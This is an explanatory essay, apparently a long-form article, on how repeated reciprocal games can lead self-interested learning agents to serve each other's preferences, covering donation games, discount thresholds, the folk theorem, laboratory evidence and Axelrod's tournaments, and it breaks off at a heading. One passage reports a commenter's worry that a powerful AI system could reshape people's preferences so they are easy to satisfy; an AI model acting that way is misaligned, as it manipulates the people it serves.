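# Why agents in repeated reciprocal interactions may come to fulfil each other's preferences

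## The claim and the game theory behind it

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you. Biologists and game theorists have studied it for decades, mostly to explain why self-interested creatures give something up to help others. It now also matters to people who train artificial agents, because agents that learn alongside each other, each from its own reward, are in much the same position. If a partner can return favours and retaliate, even an agent that cares only about its own reward has a reason to work out what the partner wants and provide it.

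Preference fulfilment is acting so that another agent gets what it wants. The term also names a motive, valuing that outcome for its own sake, and the conduct and the motive are easy to confuse. A grocer and a friend may both keep your favourite tea for you. The grocer does so instrumentally, to keep your custom, whereas the friend values your having it intrinsically.

### A hypothesis about caring, and a reply about games

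In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2023) introduced the term "preference fulfillment" for what most people would call love or kindness. He starts from the claim that people simulate one another all the time. A shopper knows not to undress and dance in the aisle because she can predict that people would stare and call the police. Two people carrying a table across a room each take the end that keeps the total walk short, usually without discussing it. Sotala argues that to care about someone, a mind that already makes such predictions only needs to find that person's predicted satisfaction rewarding in itself. For example, he has no interest in the ball-jointed dolls that a friend of his collects, but the thought of her enjoying a new one makes him happy, and if she stopped liking them he would want to know.

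He draws an optimistic conclusion for AI. A system that follows instructions well must already predict what people want, so most of the machinery for caring would arrive with ordinary progress in capabilities. (He wrote partly against the view that niceness is an accident of human ancestry.)

His own table example shows how much the argument depends on the extra component. If one of the carriers is a despot and the other his servant, the servant takes the long way round because he has modelled the despot's wishes closely and serves them exactly, but he may still hate the man. One commenter under the essay asked what the extra component is, how it works, and whether it would hold up in unfamiliar situations under heavy optimisation. Sotala answered that he did not know which combination of architecture and reward would produce it, and he offered the essay as a direction to look in.

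Another reader suggested why it might develop at all. Fulfilling other people's preferences, this reader wrote, looks like a "GTO strategy" wherever something like reciprocity operates, so its development should be "highly conditional on the simulated game theory environment". GTO is a poker term, short for "game theory optimal", for play that an opponent cannot exploit. The reader was unsure whether the point was trivial. It isn't, because it looks for the cause in an agent's surroundings rather than its mind, including who meets whom, for how long, and who can retaliate. If the reader is right, the designer of a training environment has a good deal of control over whether preference fulfilment appears in it.

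The remark does run together three claims that can hold or fail separately:

- Serving the partner pays, in that it earns the agent more of its own reward than anything else it could do.
- Training finds that policy, starting from agents that do not yet have it.
- The agent ends up valuing the partner's preferences for their own sake.

An environment can reward reciprocity without any agent in it learning to reciprocate. Even agents that learn reciprocity perfectly can drop it as soon as a partner can no longer respond in kind. A different commenter in the same thread thought people behave much like this, and gave the examples of security guards on power trips and customers who are rude to waiters. In that commenter's view, people lose the incentive to cooperate once they can get what they want without it. Sotala thought that power corrupts people by triggering drives that evolved for exploiting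 it, which an AI need not have. Calculating payoffs won't settle this disagreement, because it is about motive.

### The donation game

Whether an agent benefits from serving its partner is the easiest of the three to analyse, and game theorists have a standard model for it, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists. In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept silent.

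The donation game is a simple form of this dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* explains it with two men who each have a blood factor the other lacks. Giving blood costs the donor c and brings the recipient a larger benefit b. Each man chooses whether to cooperate by giving blood or defect by withholding it, and both choose at the same time. If c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first and the partner's second.

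| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns it 1 more either way. An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most given the others' strategies, so in a single round defection is the best response to either move. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The only equilibrium of the single round is mutual defection, where both players earn 0, although they would each earn 2 if both cooperated.

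In some prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* uses a version in which two cooperators earn €3 each, two defectors earn €1 each, and a lone defector earns €5 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore gains a player €2 against a cooperator and €1 against a defector. Researchers choose the donation game because it has only one cost and one benefit. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on how agents can learn when their reputations follow them, uses it because having two parameters keeps the mathematics tractable and separates the effect of reputation from other conflicts in the payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had nine self-interested language-model agents play a version of the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, with one agent at a time as donor, and compared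 play with and without public gossip.

### What repetition changes

The two colleagues Flood and Dresher recruited often cooperated. John Nash, the namesake of the equilibrium just defined, remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in one. In a repeated game, the players play the same game many times and can react to what has happened so far. A strategy is therefore a rule that picks a move for every possible history.

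To compare such rules, we need to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round relative to this one, so a stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … in total. It can reflect impatience, the chance that the relationship ends, or both. If an agent gives the next round's payoff 95% of the weight of this round's, and each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

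If δ = 0.9 and the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then never again, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 a round, worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. An agent that defects at once earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperation is therefore the best response, even for an agent with no interest in the partner's welfare. With δ = 0.1, always cooperating is worth only about 2.2, so defecting for 3 is better. The exact value of δ above which cooperation is the best response depends on the ratio of cost to benefit.

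The partner's rule matters as much as the discount factor, because a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if the partner responds to what it does. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating loses 1 every round and gains nothing. Against one that always cooperates, the agent does best to defect every round, which is worth 30 at δ = 0.9.

The reader's phrase "GTO strategy" needs qualifying, because game theory singles out no one strategy as optimal in the repeated game. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any discount factor, since neither gains by being the only one to give. More generally, a family of results known as the folk theorem, summarised in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), shows that a game that goes on long enough can have any payoff in equilibrium as long as both players get more than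 they would from mutual defection. A claim about optimal play therefore has to specify the other player's strategy. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. An agent facing such a strategy maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully, and so by doing what the other wants.

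None of this guarantees that agents will come to cooperate. Nowak simulated populations in which individuals copy more successful members and occasionally mutate to a random new strategy. With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of one in ten thousand, payoffs in donation games tended to stay low. With 1,000 individuals and a rate of one in a hundred, populations reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he studied, even when strategies could remember only the last round. He argues that cooperative populations usually fail by drifting into leniency, which leaves them open to defectors. In a large population, a steady supply of mutants keeps strategies diverse and slows this drift. Both populations faced the same payoffs and differed only in size and mutation rate. The simulations model evolution rather than the training of individual agents, but they show that reciprocity can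 fail to emerge even when it would bring higher payoffs.

### Learning from reward, and the biological ancestor

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an artificial agent in such a game. The agent has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on what it observes. In the repeated donation game, it might observe the last round's moves and cooperate with probability 0.6. After each action it receives a number called the reward, which here is its payoff. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high discounted total of reward become more likely. The agent isn't shown what a good move would have been. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train at once, each on its own reward, so each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Early in training, a partner may not yet reciprocate, and an agent that tries cooperating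 then loses 1 and gains nothing in return. The reward shapes the policy but doesn't determine what, if anything, the trained agent cares about.

Biologists met the same puzzle earlier in natural selection, which has no designer and works over generations. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) presented a model in which selection favours costly help to others because the help is returned, and can work against cheaters who accept help without returning it. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal cleans another, to the warning cries of birds, and to human beings. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* lists among his conditions a low cost of helping, a high benefit from help received, a good chance of meeting again, and trust. The first three correspond to c, b and δ. Trivers also recognised the prisoner's dilemma in reciprocal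 altruism.

Trivers proposed that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, suspicion, moralistic anger and parts of guilt are adaptations that regulate the exchange of help. If so, exchange that benefited our ancestors left their descendants with feelings that make a friend's welfare matter in itself. His proposal describes how beneficial conduct could give rise to a motive, though only in one lineage with its particular history. It is much less clear whether reward-based training does anything similar. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* separates models in which selection acts directly on what players do from models in which it acts on their utility functions, which the players then pursue rationally. The emotions Trivers described fit the second kind better, but an algorithm that reinforces actions need not produce new preferences.

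A later forum post, *select agent specifications as natural abstractions*, restates the hypothesis as one agent assigning positive utility to another agent's utility. In the simplest form, an agent's utility is its own payoff plus α times its partner's. Giving in the donation game lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, which changes the giver's utility by 3α − 1. An agent with α above one third therefore gives even in a single round with a stranger, while an agent with α = 0 gives only as long as its partner's likely response makes giving worthwhile. In a long game with a responsive partner, both agents make the same moves.

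### When cooperating is fulfilling a preference

In the donation game, the partner always wants the agent to cooperate, because cooperation adds 3 to the partner's payoff whatever the partner does. Cooperating is the agent's only way to help, and the agent can know that it helps without a model of anyone's mind. These features are convenient for a proof, but they also mean that an agent can master the game without learning anything about preferences. It only has to learn that one of its two actions tends to bring good returns.

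In other situations, an agent can cooperate without fulfilling the other's preferences. The simplest cause is not knowing what the other wants. Sotala mentions wanting a friend to have vanilla ice cream although he himself prefers chocolate, and an agent that generously buys the friend chocolate spends money without fulfilling that preference. The payoffs can also be the cause. Nowak points out that in some prisoner's dilemmas players earn more by taking turns to exploit each other than by cooperating every round. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Taking turns averages 1.25 a round, so both players would prefer it to steady cooperation. This can never happen in the donation game. With c = 1 and b = 3, for example, taking turns averages 1 and steady cooperation earns 2.

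The servant with the table obeys to escape punishment, so he fulfils a preference without mutual gain. A commenter on Sotala's essay warned that a powerful system that aimed to keep people's preferences satisfied could also change those preferences until they were easy to satisfy. A payoff table rules out this option. In the donation game, for example, the designer fixes what each player wants before the first round, and no move can change it.

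## Checking whether serving a partner pays

In the running example, the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, the partner cooperated until the agent first defected, and then never cooperated again. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. It makes a good first check because no rule punishes a defection more heavily. If steady cooperation isn't worthwhile for the agent against grim trigger, it won't be against any milder rule.

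### The threshold

An agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner earns b − c a round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it earns b this round. After that the partner gives nothing, so the agent's best reply is to give nothing either, and both earn 0. Cooperating is at least as good if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. In the running example, the threshold is 1/3. At that value, cooperation is worth 2/(2/3) = 3, the same as a single defection.

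The agent can't improve on this by cooperating for a while and defecting later, since it faces the same choice after ten rounds of cooperation as at the start. Two agents that both use grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least c/b. Their threats are also credible, because once one of them has defected, each expects the other to defect from then on, and defecting is the best response.

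The same condition can be written as c ≤ δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). The left side is what the agent saves by not giving today, and the right side is what the relationship is worth from tomorrow on. At δ = 0.9, the agent would give up 18 to save 1 by not giving. This form is easier to adapt to more complicated environments.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. If g is the extra amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, the threshold is g/(1 + g). In the running example, g is 0.5, so the threshold is again 1/3. In the euro game of the previous section, g is 1 and the threshold is 1/2.

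The calculation requires three payoffs: what the agent gets per round of mutual service, from letting the partner down once, and after the partner has withdrawn. If there is no payoff table, a designer can estimate all three by running scripted agents before training anything.

### Finding δ in a training environment

In most training environments, δ has to be calculated from two quantities. One is the learning algorithm's discount factor, usually written γ, which applies at every time step. The other is the chance s that a pairing continues from one round to the next, which the environment determines. If a round takes one step, δ = γs. With γ = 0.99 and s = 0.9, pairings last ten rounds on average and δ is about 0.89, far above the threshold. With s = 0.3, δ is below 0.3, too low for cooperation to be worthwhile whatever the value of γ.

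A round often takes many steps. If the agents have to walk k steps across a map before they can help each other again, δ includes a factor of γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.366 over 100 steps, just above 1/3, and 0.331 over 110 steps, just below it. Enlarging the map can therefore remove the incentive to reciprocate even if the payoffs stay the same.

The algebra is the same whether δ comes from impatience or from the risk that the interaction will end, but the source seems to affect how people behave somewhat. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount rate in the laboratory and found that participants defected more, and used grim trigger less, when they expected longer interactions.

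### Partners who meet only now and then

Many environments draw partners from a pool. Suppose the agent recognises a given partner and meets it with probability w in each later round. This partner responds only to how the agent has treated it, and the agent's dealings with everyone else go on regardless. The relationship's future is then worth δw(b − c) + δ²w(b − c) + …, so serving this partner pays if

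c ≤ δw(b − c)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the right side is 18w, so meeting about once every 18 rounds is enough. If the environment pairs agents at random, w is 1 divided by the number of other agents, and the pool can hold up to 19 agents. At δ = 0.99, it can hold up to 199.

All this depends on agents recognising their partners. When they can't, a victim can't single out the defector. Cooperation may still be an equilibrium in theory, because each player can respond to a defection by defecting against everyone it meets, so that the damage spreads through the group and eventually reaches whoever started it. Duffy and Ochs, whose experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette re-examine, tested this with people in anonymous groups of six and fourteen, using a δ of 0.9 and payoffs equivalent to a donation game in which b is twice c. After a little experience, cooperation in both group sizes fell to about the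 level of one-shot games, whereas in fixed pairs it rose slightly. Had the participants recognised each other, the groups of six would have passed the test above (9w = 1.8, against a cost of 1).

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The threshold is a special case of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the theorem for games in general, where each player must receive more than the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to, rather than more than the payoff from mutual defection.

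James Friedman had proved a simpler version in 1971. In his proof, players who see a deviation switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the threat is credible. That is enough for the donation game, because mutual defection is an equilibrium that gives each player 0, the worst payoff a partner can inflict. Fudenberg and Maskin's extension matters in games where players can hurt each other more than the one-shot equilibrium does, usually by lowering their own payoffs too. With two players, both hold each other's payoffs down for a set number of rounds after a deviation and then return to their earlier play. With three or more, the punishers may need a reward for punishing, so the theorem requires a technical condition that makes such rewards possible.

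The theorem allows lopsided arrangements as well as full mutual service. Suppose the agent gives every round and its partner gives only every other round, with each threatening to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The agent averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 a round and the partner (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The agent is most tempted to defect in a round when the partner gives. Defecting then earns it 3, while continuing is worth (2 − δ)/(1 − δ²), which exceeds 3 once δ is above about 0.77. At δ = 0.9 the arrangement is an equilibrium. The agent maximises its own reward by serving a partner that does half as much for it, because it would earn nothing in the rounds after a defection.

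Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022) note in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* that repetition can add equilibria but never remove those of the single round, so constant mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. An agent trained among defectors may therefore play optimally by never giving, though the same policy would be a serious mistake among reciprocators.

The threshold c/b is more decisive when δ is below it, because constant defection is then the only equilibrium of the donation game. If trained agents keep serving each other at δ = 0.2, the returns can't explain it. Either the agents haven't finished learning, or they can't condition their behaviour finely enough to defect, or something other than their own payoff is driving them.

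### A known last round

So far the agents have not known which round would be their last. Suppose instead that both know the game will run for exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round back to the first. Each agent earns 0 when each could have earned 200.

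This result bothered economists because people who play such games in experiments usually cooperate for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, offered an explanation that still assumes self-interest and a known last round. They supposed that the column player gives a small probability ε to the row player being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

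An ordinary, self-interested row player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. As soon as it defects against a partner that has just cooperated, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, the argument from the last round applies, and both earn 0 for the rest of the game. The column player also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose ε is 0.1 and 100 rounds remain. If the column player cooperates until the row player first defects, and then always defects, it has a one in ten chance of earning 200 and otherwise loses at most 1, so its expected payoff is at least 19.

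Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. With the running example's payoffs and ε = 0.1, their formula implies that the players can defect only in the last 53 rounds, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or ten thousand. With ε = 0.01, they can defect only in the last 503. Both results hold in equilibria where no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are loose, so defection could start much later.

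Very little doubt is needed to sustain cooperation. It survives even if the column player knows that the row player isn't bound to tit-for-tat, as long as the row player isn't sure that the column player knows this. Kreps and colleagues also considered doubts about payoffs. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, then even players who don't value cooperation for its own sake can cooperate until near the end of the game. Both players must have this doubt, and each must also expect the other to cooperate.

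The main model produces reciprocity because it includes the possibility that a player is a reciprocator. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that by varying the kind of unusual behaviour that players suspect in each other, while keeping its probability arbitrarily small, they could reproduce every outcome that the folk theorem allows in the infinite game. Uncertainty about a partner therefore favours cooperation only if the partner might be a type that encourages it, such as a reciprocator. The nearest equivalent in training to including a possible reciprocator would be to mix a few fixed tit-for-tat players into the pool.

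It is simpler not to have a known last round. A designer can end episodes at random, or fix their length and keep the agents from counting rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. Suppose an agent remembers only the previous round's moves and faces a grim-trigger partner, with no discounting. It can't save its defection for the end because the last round looks like the ones before it, so in any episode of three or more rounds it does best to cooperate throughout. If the designer adds a step counter to the agent's observations, or gives it enough memory to count rounds, defecting in the last round becomes the better policy.

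People respond to a known ending too, though less drastically than the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round of finite games, but not when the game ends at random. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with random endings than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. The unravelling argument also implies that payoffs and length shouldn't matter in a finite game, but in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that both significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller directly tested the explanation by Kreps and colleagues and judged it a good predictor of their participants' behaviour.

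### How far above the threshold people cooperate

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, and participants played several games, usually with a new partner each time. About two thirds of the choices come from papers that at least one of them co-wrote, but they report that the main results hold in other researchers' data alone.

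One of the cases for which they estimate cooperation has the same payoffs as the running example after rescaling. The table shows the estimated share of people who cooperate in the first round, depending on δ and the number of repeated games already played.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

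Beginners hardly respond to δ, but they respond strongly once they have experience, and below the threshold of 1/3 cooperation shrinks to a small minority. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, had shown the same decline wherever cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. But at δ = 0.5, well above the threshold, half of the experienced players still defect in the first round.

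A likely reason is that the threshold assumes a partner who is certain to reciprocate. Suppose instead that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. An agent that uses grim trigger itself can expect 2p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p), and one that always defects can expect 3p. Cooperation is better if p is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). At δ = 0.4 the agent has to be 75% confident in its partner, at δ = 0.5 it has to be 50% confident, and at δ = 0.9 a chance of one in eighteen will do. (The same fraction came up in the pool, because a partner that may not reciprocate and a partner that may not turn up reduce the expected returns in the same way.)

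Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to reciprocate or always defect. For the donation game that means δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), or 1/2 in the running example. In the pooled experiments, where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Where it was risk dominant, 63% cooperated in the opening round of their fifteenth game, compared with 20% where it was not. Rates still varied widely among the risk-dominant cases, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates only where cooperating was worthwhile even with very little confidence that the partner would reciprocate. For the running example this suggests aiming for a δ nearer 0.9 than 0.5, at least if the agents are people.

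The confidence a player needs in its partner also depends on how much a lone cooperator loses, which the equilibrium threshold leaves out. Two of the experiments had δ = 0.875 and thresholds of 1/4 and 1/3, so both were far into the range where cooperation is an equilibrium. In one, a lone cooperator lost a third of what mutual cooperation was worth, a player needed roughly 5% confidence in its partner, and 86% of participants opened their seventh game by cooperating. In the other, the loss was three and a half times what mutual cooperation was worth, a player needed 35% confidence, and only about a third of participants opened that game by cooperating. In a donation game, a lone cooperator's loss always equals the gain from defecting, so a designer who tests only donation games won't notice this risk.

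Chance also matters. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if their last game had run for fifteen rounds rather than five. When people start close to the required level of confidence, a few early encounters may decide whether a group comes to cooperate. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated this with a simple model in which experience changes only the opening move of each game, and later moves depend only on the previous round's outcome. It predicted cooperation in data it hadn't been fitted to at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods did. However, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still say it is unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

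We shouldn't use these percentages to predict how trained agents will behave, because people arrive at the laboratory already knowing how to reciprocate. In most of the experiments that allow an estimate, most participants always defected or played grim trigger or tit-for-tat. An untrained policy doesn't start with a set of strategies like these, and whether it learns one depends on the learning algorithm.

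The experiments also give some evidence about why people cooperate. If people cooperated in repeated games out of generosity, those who give away more money in a one-off "dictator game", in which the other player has no say, should cooperate more. Dreber and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found this link only in games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. Most of their participants said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. Reuben and Suetens let participants choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Participants defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated there even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

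## Choosing how to answer good and bad turns

Grim trigger gives a partner the strongest possible reason to cooperate, but few designers would want their agents to use it. One defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for good, and both players lose its future gains. Tit-for-tat is milder, because it returns to cooperating as soon as the partner does. In the donation game, it still makes cooperation worthwhile once δ reaches c/b, the same threshold as for grim trigger. A partner can try to exploit tit-for-tat by defecting every round or by alternating between defection and cooperation. With c = 1 and b = 3, alternating earns the partner 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, and neither plan beats steady cooperation unless δ is below 1/3.

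Researchers have proposed hundreds of other rules, and for a long time they compared them mainly by running tournaments.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had worked on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it. Fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod used the payoffs of the euro game, counted in points, and the program with the highest total won.

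Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit-for-tat, which was also the simplest entry. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score table, in which tit-for-tat averages 504 points a match. Two players who always cooperated would earn 600 each, and two who always defected would earn 200 each.

Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs, including the random one, and tit-for-tat won again. This time the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be, so they couldn't plan to defect at the end.

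Tit-for-tat won on total points without outscoring a single partner. It never defects more often than its partner has, so it can at best draw a match, but its matches tended to go well for both sides. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all "nice", meaning never the first to defect, and they earned close to 600 points with one another. Their ranking therefore depended on their scores against the other programs, and largely on two that Axelrod called kingmakers. James Friedman's entry, grim trigger, was also nice but came seventh. It earned 207 points against one kingmaker and 307 against the other, while tit-for-tat earned 597 against each because, unlike grim trigger, it resumes cooperating when its partner does.

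Axelrod concluded that players should not envy their partner's score, should not be the first to defect, should return both cooperation and defection, and should not be too clever.

### What later tournaments changed

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues examined how much Axelrod's result depended on the tournament's format. If Axelrod had counted matches won rather than points, tit-for-tat would have come last. They also divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and let the group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7%, so the evidence for niceness held up better than the evidence for tit-for-tat.

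In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code for the tournament's entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile.

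The mix of programs suited tit-for-tat. They cooperated on 75% of moves on average, partly because the entrants had read about the first tournament before designing them. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten. It did no better in an error-free tournament of 272 programs, where researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen rather than writing them by hand. The trained programs cooperated with other strong programs and seem to have exploited the weak ones. Their success is a little less impressive because their developers had trained them against many of the programs they met.

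In the largest study of this kind, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments with strategies sampled from a set of 195. No strategy did well in all of them. Axelrod's advice to be nice held up in long games and games without errors. His advice to reciprocate also held up, although the right balance varied. Winners were quicker to retaliate in short matches and more generous when moves could go wrong. Contrary to his warnings against envy and cleverness, the winners tended to be a little envious, and many were complicated. They also tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their tournament.

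Some tournament results have little to do with reciprocity. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs in an anniversary tournament in 2004. The programs could recognise each other and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places. A program that sacrifices its own score for a teammate serves its partner, but not because the partner will reciprocate.

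### When a player makes a mistake

Tit-for-tat's main weakness is easiest to see when it plays a copy of itself. Suppose both players have been cooperating and the agent defects once by accident.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 3, −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1, 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 |
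| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1, 3 |

In round 3 the partner copies the agent's defection while the agent copies the partner's cooperation. In round 4 the agent defects and the partner cooperates. Each player keeps punishing the other for the previous punishment, and both get an average payoff of 1 a round instead of 2.

Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the player who is due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another mistake restarts the alternation. Mistakes are equally likely to push the pair either way, so in the long run they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating, and each player cooperates in half of all rounds. This holds however rare mistakes are, if the game is long enough. With a 1% error rate, the first mistake comes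 after about 50 rounds on average.

Artificial agents make many such mistakes while they train, because most reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes have them try random actions. Confusion between partners may have a similar effect. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) finds that reciprocity requires more forgiveness when a player's several relationships affect one another.

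The alternation also shows that tit-for-tat's threat isn't quite credible. When δ is above 1/3, a player whose tit-for-tat partner has just defected would do better by cooperating than by retaliating.

**Tit-for-two-tats** retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated mistakes. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. But a partner that understands the rule can defect every other round without being punished. The partner averages 2.5 a round, and the player using tit-for-two-tats averages 0.5.

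**Generous tit-for-tat** avoids this by forgiving at random. It always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. A partner that defects saves c now, but its chance of receiving b in the next round falls from 1 to q, so it loses (1 − q)b on average. In a long game, the partner does worse by defecting if c is less than (1 − q)b. So q must stay below 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in the running example.

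If the future counts for less, agents can forgive less. The limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − c/(δb), which is about 0.63 at δ = 0.9 and 1/3 at δ = 0.5. It reaches zero at the threshold, δ = 1/3, where only plain tit-for-tat is left.

Forgiving even a few defections keeps cooperation high when players sometimes make errors. With 1% errors, two players that forgive one defection in ten cooperate in about 92% of rounds, and two that forgive six in ten cooperate in 98%. But against a player that always defects, one that forgives six in ten (q = 0.6) still cooperates in 60% of rounds and gets nothing in return.

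**Win-stay, lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned 2 or 3, and otherwise switches. So it cooperates only if both players made the same move last time. If two agents use it and one defects by accident, that agent earns 3 and defects again, while its partner earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation in the next round.

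This rule is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, an agent using it cooperates every second round to try for a better result, so the defector averages b/2. The defector would do better by cooperating, which yields b − c, only if b is greater than 2c. The running example meets this condition, since defecting averages 1.5 and cooperating yields 2. The rule also requires more patience than tit-for-tat, because δ must be above c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the example, rather than 1/3.

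Which of these rules does best depends on the rules it plays against. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that win-stay, lose-shift displaces generous tit-for-tat in evolving populations. But *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that when Wu and Axelrod played several rules against the 63 programs of the second tournament with 1% errors, generous tit-for-tat did well and win-stay, lose-shift did badly. "Contrite" tit-for-tat, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes without hitting back, also did well. An evolving population gradually fills up with successful rules, whereas Axelrod's tournament included many programs that win-stay, lose-shift kept trying in vain to cooperate with.

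### Strategies that fix the split

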